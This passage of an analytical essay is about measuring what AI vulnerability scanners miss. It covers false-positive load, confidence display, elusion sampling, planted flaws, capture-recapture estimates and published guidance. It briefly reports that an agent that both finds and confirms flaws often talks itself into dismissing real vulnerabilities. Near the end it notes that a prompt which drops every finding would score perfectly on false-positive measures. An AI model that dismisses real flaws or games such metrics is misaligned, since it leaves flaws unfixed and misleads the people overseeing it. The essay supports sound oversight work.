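In *Needle problem?* (October 2026), Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, estimates that AI has increased both real and worthless vulnerability reports about tenfold. Reviewers can close obvious junk quickly, but a plausible report that turns out to be wrong takes a skilled person an hour. Bugcrowd and others designed their queues to avoid rejecting any real vulnerability, which meant giving every plausible report the benefit of the doubt. Ellis still supports that principle but thinks the queues can't handle the current volume.

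He also points out that a wrong rejection can discourage later reports as well as leave the flaw in place. The researcher may stop sending reports, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it, so V should include both possibilities.

Microsoft's workload, like curl's, grew even though the reports got better. According to figures Ellis recounts from a talk, submissions to Microsoft had grown tenfold to around 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist, so that 24% takes at least 2,400 hours a month, the full-time work of about 15 people or more.

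Other practitioners worry about both kinds of error. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 people who work in security operations, describes how time spent on false alerts makes analysts more likely to overlook real threats. It also identifies over-reliance on language models as a central concern. In a survey of developers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time. Overly long or complex comments were a problem for 53%, and too many comments for 39%.

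A longer queue can lower s because reviewers may spend less time on each finding or lose focus, and because real findings become rarer and easier to dismiss if most of the extra ones are false. It also raises h. With h at the $180 used earlier for a busy queue and s at 0.7, a human check is the cheapest choice only for findings with a 4.3% to 5.7% chance of being real. If s falls to 0.5, a human check is never the cheapest choice.

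Lowering a scanner's threshold could reduce the number of real flaws that reviewers recognise. In the earlier example, the scanner reported 50 real flaws at the strict setting and 80 at the loose one. If reviewers recognise 80% of the 50, they catch 40. At the loose setting, they catch fewer than 40 if they recognise less than half of the 80.

The evidence doesn't suggest that such a large drop is typical. Even if the fall in Layman and Roden's averages from 78% to 69% was real, reviewers would recognise more flaws at the loose setting (about 55) than at the strict one (about 39). But a team that measures s in a quiet week could easily overestimate it for a busy one.

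### Whether to show the machine's confidence

Layman and Roden cite experiments in which people who learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on roughly that share of its alarms. This would be a poor way to treat security findings, because reviewers who investigated only a quarter of the findings rated at 25%, and couldn't tell in advance which were real, would miss three quarters of the real flaws among them. At the prices used here, all of those findings are worth checking or reporting.

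People in such experiments also tended to either follow every alarm or ignore every alarm when they had too little information to check them. A confidence score is therefore safer alongside evidence the reviewer can check, such as a proof of concept or the path of an attacker's input through the code. A fluent explanation may not be enough. Sánchez warns that explanations can raise trust without helping people tell correct output from incorrect. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, tying explanations more closely to the code barely changed trust ratings, and participants relied mainly on their own reading of the code.

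MASAI's radiologists saw the risk scores and did well, so showing a score doesn't have to be harmful. But the trial had no comparison group in which the scores were hidden. Security has even less evidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a 40-person experiment on how to present confidence to analysts, but leaves it for future work.

For now, a cautious team could use the confidence score to route findings but hide it from reviewers until they have recorded a first verdict. Sánchez similarly suggests that clinicians form their own view before consulting an AI. The team would also have to shuffle each reviewer's list, because sorting it by confidence would reveal roughly how each finding scored.

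## Estimating what the automated reviewer missed or dropped

People learn a scanner's precision by checking whether its findings are real, but they don't learn its recall this way because they never see the flaws it missed or dropped. Suppose two scanners each report 20 findings, 18 of them real. One audited a program with 20 flaws and found 90% of them, while the other audited a program with 200 and found 9%. An overseer who sees only the two lists can't tell which scanner found the larger share of flaws.

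The number of findings can't be used to estimate how many flaws the reviewer missed either. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a trial in which AI models produced 407 findings across nine government organisations. Those could be nearly all the flaws in the code or a small fraction of them.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a scanner that the company runs on 128 of its own repositories. Cloudflare doesn't claim a false-negative rate, because nobody has a list of every real bug in a codebase. Instead, it checks whether repeated runs still find new bugs, and they do. A single run of an early version found only about half of the bugs that several runs found. New bugs in a later run prove that the earlier runs missed something, but a run with no new bugs doesn't prove that the scanner has found everything, because a model that gives the same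 answer every time will find nothing new on its second run, however much it missed on the first.

About 12,057 of Cloudflare's 20,799 raw candidates survived validation. The other 8,700 or so included duplicates, findings that still needed reproducing and findings that the validator rejected. Checking some of the rejected findings by hand would help estimate how many were real.

### Sampling the dropped findings

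Lawyers have a well-developed version of this check, called an elusion test. In a lawsuit, a company may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection too large to read in full, so software ranks the documents and reviewers set aside the low-ranked ones without reading them. The reviewers then read a random sample of those documents to estimate what share is relevant. *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes the test as a feature of Relativity's document-review software.

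A security team could do the same with dropped findings:

1. Keep every dropped finding, along with the evidence for it.
2. Draw a sample at random.
3. Mix the sample into the ordinary review queue, so that reviewers don't know which findings the filter dropped.
4. Count the real flaws and calculate how many the whole pile could contain.

Suppose the filter dropped 10,000 findings, and the team checks 300 and finds no real flaws. If 1% of the dropped findings were real flaws, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, or 100 real flaws. When a sample contains no real flaws, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this bound.

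The 300 checks take 150 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for the whole pile. At the earlier prices, a finding is worth checking if it has more than a 1% chance of being real, so this result is just enough to justify dropping the pile. One real flaw in the sample would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. If a missed flaw costs $60,000 instead of $6,000, the upper bound has to fall to 0.1% to justify dropping the pile, which takes about 3,000 checks with no real flaws.

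The same sample can imply very different levels of recall. If the filter let through 400 real flaws and dropped at most 100, it kept at least 80% of those it received. If it let through only 20 and again dropped at most 100, it may have kept as few as 17%.

ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example with more documents in *There is no one-size-fits-all sample size appropriate for TAR validation*. Reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 from the discard pile. The pile could then contain from 60 to 810 relevant documents, which puts recall between 83% and 99%.

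Some lawyers have relied on standard sample sizes instead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399, the sample size that gives a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin applies to the share of documents that are relevant, not to recall. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that the margin for recall can be several times larger. They think such a sample may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

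A team can learn more from a sample of dropped findings by dividing them into categories first. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, did this with 591 papers it had excluded. A second reader checked 122 of them, including at least two from each of 41 exclusion categories, and found seven that belonged in the review. Weighted by category size, the estimated share of wrong exclusions was 4.5%, with a range of 0.7% to 8.4%. A security team could likewise sample each class of flaw separately, since a filter that handles injection flaws well may wrongly dismiss most cryptography flaws.

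The literature review estimated its recall at 98.6%, but only "within the retrieved candidate pool". The same limit applies to every elusion test of dropped findings, which can't detect a flaw if the scanner never produced a finding to sample.

The people checking the sample can also make mistakes. If they recognise only 70% of real flaws and find none in a sample of 300, the pile could still hold up to about 142 real flaws, not 100. Grossman and Cormack add that the error has no known limit if reviewers know or can guess the earlier verdict. They compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people who knew the answer.

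Testing one filter also reveals little about the whole process. Grossman and Cormack give an example in which three successive steps keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the relevant documents, so only 42% survive all three. If a scanner initially flags 70% of the flaws, its filter keeps 80% of those and reviewers recognise 75% of the flaws they receive, a test of the filter's dropped findings measures only the 80%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that people have already accepted or rejected. For a security team, that means rechecking some findings that its own reviewers dismissed.

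### Planting known flaws

A team can measure the losses that an elusion test leaves out by planting known flaws in a private copy of the code. The team runs the whole process on that copy, including the human review, and counts how many of the planted flaws come out as confirmed findings. If the process keeps a log, the team can also see whether the scanner failed to flag a flaw, the filter dropped it or a person dismissed it.

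If the team plants 40 flaws and the process finds 32, its recall on planted flaws is 80%. With only 40 flaws, the true figure could plausibly be from 65% to 90%. If the process also finds 60 natural flaws, the team can use the 80% to estimate that the code had about 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 of them, so about 15 remain.

That last step assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which may well be false. If recall on natural flaws is 50%, the code had 120 of them and 60 remain undetected.

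Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. People tend to plant the kinds of flaws they know about, which are also the kinds that toolmakers design scanners to find. A planted flaw is often a small change in one place, such as a deleted check, and it may look out of place in the surrounding code. Natural flaws in mature software have already survived tests, reviews and earlier scanners, so those that remain tend to be hard to find. MDASH's perfect score on 21 planted flaws is therefore weak evidence about its recall on natural ones.

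A team could instead undo old security fixes to put natural flaws back into the code. This avoids artificial patterns, but the published fixes may be in an AI model's training data. Like any test against a list of known flaws, it also covers only flaws that somebody managed to find. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) measures recall against a snapshot of published vulnerabilities. It calls the share of a tool's reports that match the snapshot "overlap" rather than precision, because that share measures only agreement with the current list.

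### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered flaws without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals by tagging and releasing one batch, then catching a second and checking how many have tags. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen developed the method for fish in 1896, and Lincoln developed it independently for waterfowl in 1930. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists estimating the number of faults in large codebases among the method's later uses.

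In an audit, two reviewers take the place of the two catches. Suppose reviewer A finds 60 real flaws, reviewer B finds 50, and 20 are in both lists. A found 20 of B's 50 flaws, or 40%. If B's flaws are typical of all the flaws in the code, A found about 40% of the total, which is therefore 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. The general formula is:

total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 60 that both missed. This estimate is rough. A standard correction for small numbers gives a total of about 147 flaws, with a 95% range of roughly 109 to 186, so the number that both missed could be anywhere from about 19 to 96.

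Dedaub's test on smart contracts has enough detail for this calculation. The human auditors found 61 serious bugs and the AI agents found 48, with 32 in common, so together they found 77. The formula gives a total of about 92, so both groups may have missed about 15.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently, that each flaw is equally likely to be found and that the code doesn't change between the two audits. The team also has to discard false findings and correctly match the ones that describe the same flaw. The table shows how the estimate changes when some of these assumptions fail.

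| Situation | Found by A, B and both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 60, 50, 20 | 150 | 150 |
| Another 150 flaws are of a type that neither can recognise | 60, 50, 20 | 150 | 300 |
| Each finds half of 100 easy flaws and a tenth of 100 hard ones | 60, 60, 26 | 138 | 200 |
| Each specialises in a different type of flaw | 60, 50, 5 | 600 | 150 |
| The team fails to match half of the shared flaws | 60, 50, 10 | 300 | 150 |

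Shared blind spots are the most serious problem for AI reviewers. The reviewers' lists are identical in the first two rows, but the reviewers missed 60 flaws in the first and 210 in the second, and the team could not tell the difference from the lists. Similar AI models probably share many blind spots, just as they share many errors. The third row shows that the estimate can be too low even without a complete blind spot, because both reviewers tend to find the same easy flaws. This tendency probably affects the Dedaub estimate too.

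*Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) describes similar problems with using the method to count research papers. Later surveys of a field often cite the earlier ones, so their reference lists aren't independent, and new papers keep appearing. An AI reviewer that has read another reviewer's report isn't independent either, and a codebase also keeps changing.

If shared blind spots are the main problem, a team can treat the estimate of missed flaws as a minimum. An estimate of 60 is then a good reason to keep looking, but flaws may remain even if the estimate is zero. Specialised reviewers and unmatched duplicates raise the estimate, so the team has to rule those out first.

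According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the calculation also requires the number of defects that only the first inspector found, the number that only the second found and the number that both found. A scanner that merges duplicates and keeps only one reviewer's name loses this information.

### Contrast Security's comparison of AI scanners

*AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, August 2026) reports on a test by Contrast Security in which three AI scanners examined the same 50,000-line Java application. Contrast Security gives more detail in *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. One scanner used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with basic instructions, another used the same model as a group of specialised agents, and the third was a test version of Anthropic's Claude Security, running on Claude Opus 4.7.

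The scanners produced 59 different findings. Only three (5%) came from all of them, while 42 came from just one. Results also varied between runs of the same scanner. When Contrast ran the basic scanner three times, only 6 of about 35 different findings (17%) appeared in every run. With Opus, 7 of about 28 (25%) did.

Many of the findings that only one of the three scanners reported may be false, so the differences between their results don't show that together they find a large share of the flaws. Contrast checked all the high- and critical-severity findings and judged "a meaningful portion" to be false alarms. Different scanners are unlikely to produce the same false alarms.

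Even if every finding were real, low agreement between scanners would suggest that together they had found only a small share of the flaws. Suppose two independent scanners each find 20 real flaws. If 16 are the same, they have found 24 of an estimated 25 flaws. If only two are the same, they have found 38 of an estimated 200, or 19%. The combined list is longer in the second case, but the scanners have probably missed far more.

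Contrast similarly takes the 5% as a sign that each scanner is missing real flaws. But it doesn't report how many real flaws each scanner found, so its figures can't support a capture-recapture estimate. All three scanners also used Claude models, so they probably share blind spots.

The 5% figure is a poor measure of agreement because the group of agents reported only eight findings, so at most 8 of the 59 (14%) could have come from all three scanners. The published counts are also inconsistent. The scanners reported 63 findings in total (36, 8 and 19), but the stated overlaps would require 79. Contrast may have combined figures from different runs.

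Contrast sells software that monitors applications while they run, and it concludes in its article that most organisations lack such monitoring. It also chose code that had already been through years of security testing, which would have removed many of the easy flaws that all three scanners might have found. Still, the results show that one AI scan can differ a lot from the next, which fits Cloudflare's experience.

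Contrast also tested AI models as filters. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9% of the findings, marked 57% for further analysis, and presumably rejected the other 28% or so. Security engineers found that half of the remaining findings were false. Contrast does not report how many of the rejected findings were real.

### What published guidance asks for

In October 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a guide to using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. In its announcement, OpenSSF (2026) advises developers to find possible flaws in one step and confirm them in another, because an agent that does both at once "often convinces itself to dismiss actual vulnerabilities". Separating the steps addresses one cause of wrongly dropped findings, but a separate validator can also reject real flaws, as Galea Curmi and Wilde found.

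OpenSSF also recommends running AI repeatedly, with several approaches, until it stops finding anything useful. One approach can find what another misses, but the advice gives no way to estimate what all of them missed. Deciding when to stop has been a similar problem in document review, where Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most stopping rules for one common type of AI-assisted review had no valid statistical guarantee.

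The guidance is clearer about human responsibility. OpenSSF wants a person to approve an AI agent's risky actions and to review every AI-written patch before anyone merges it. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler) supports this with a 2026 benchmark in which the best agent correctly fixed only 59% of the vulnerabilities. An earlier guide, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), tells projects to assess each report in their own context rather than rely on an outsider's severity rating. It also recommends a written threat model, which states what the software should and shouldn't protect against. Maintainers can cite it when they reject a report.

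Government advice also focuses on false alarms. *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's NCSC, asks organisations to have processes for filtering out false positives, prioritising what remains and fixing root causes. That list doesn't include checking what the filter removed. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that Britain's cyber agency gives very similar advice and also recommends that experienced staff guide and validate the AI's work.

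OpenSSF tells developers to set up logging before they start, but the key points in its announcement don't mention keeping or sampling rejected findings. Aniszczyk and colleagues suggest judging prompts by security outcomes, such as fewer false positives and less triage time. A prompt that made the scanner drop every finding would score perfectly on both measures. Developers could detect this problem by also measuring what share of planted flaws the scanner reports, or what share of a sample of dropped findings are real flaws.
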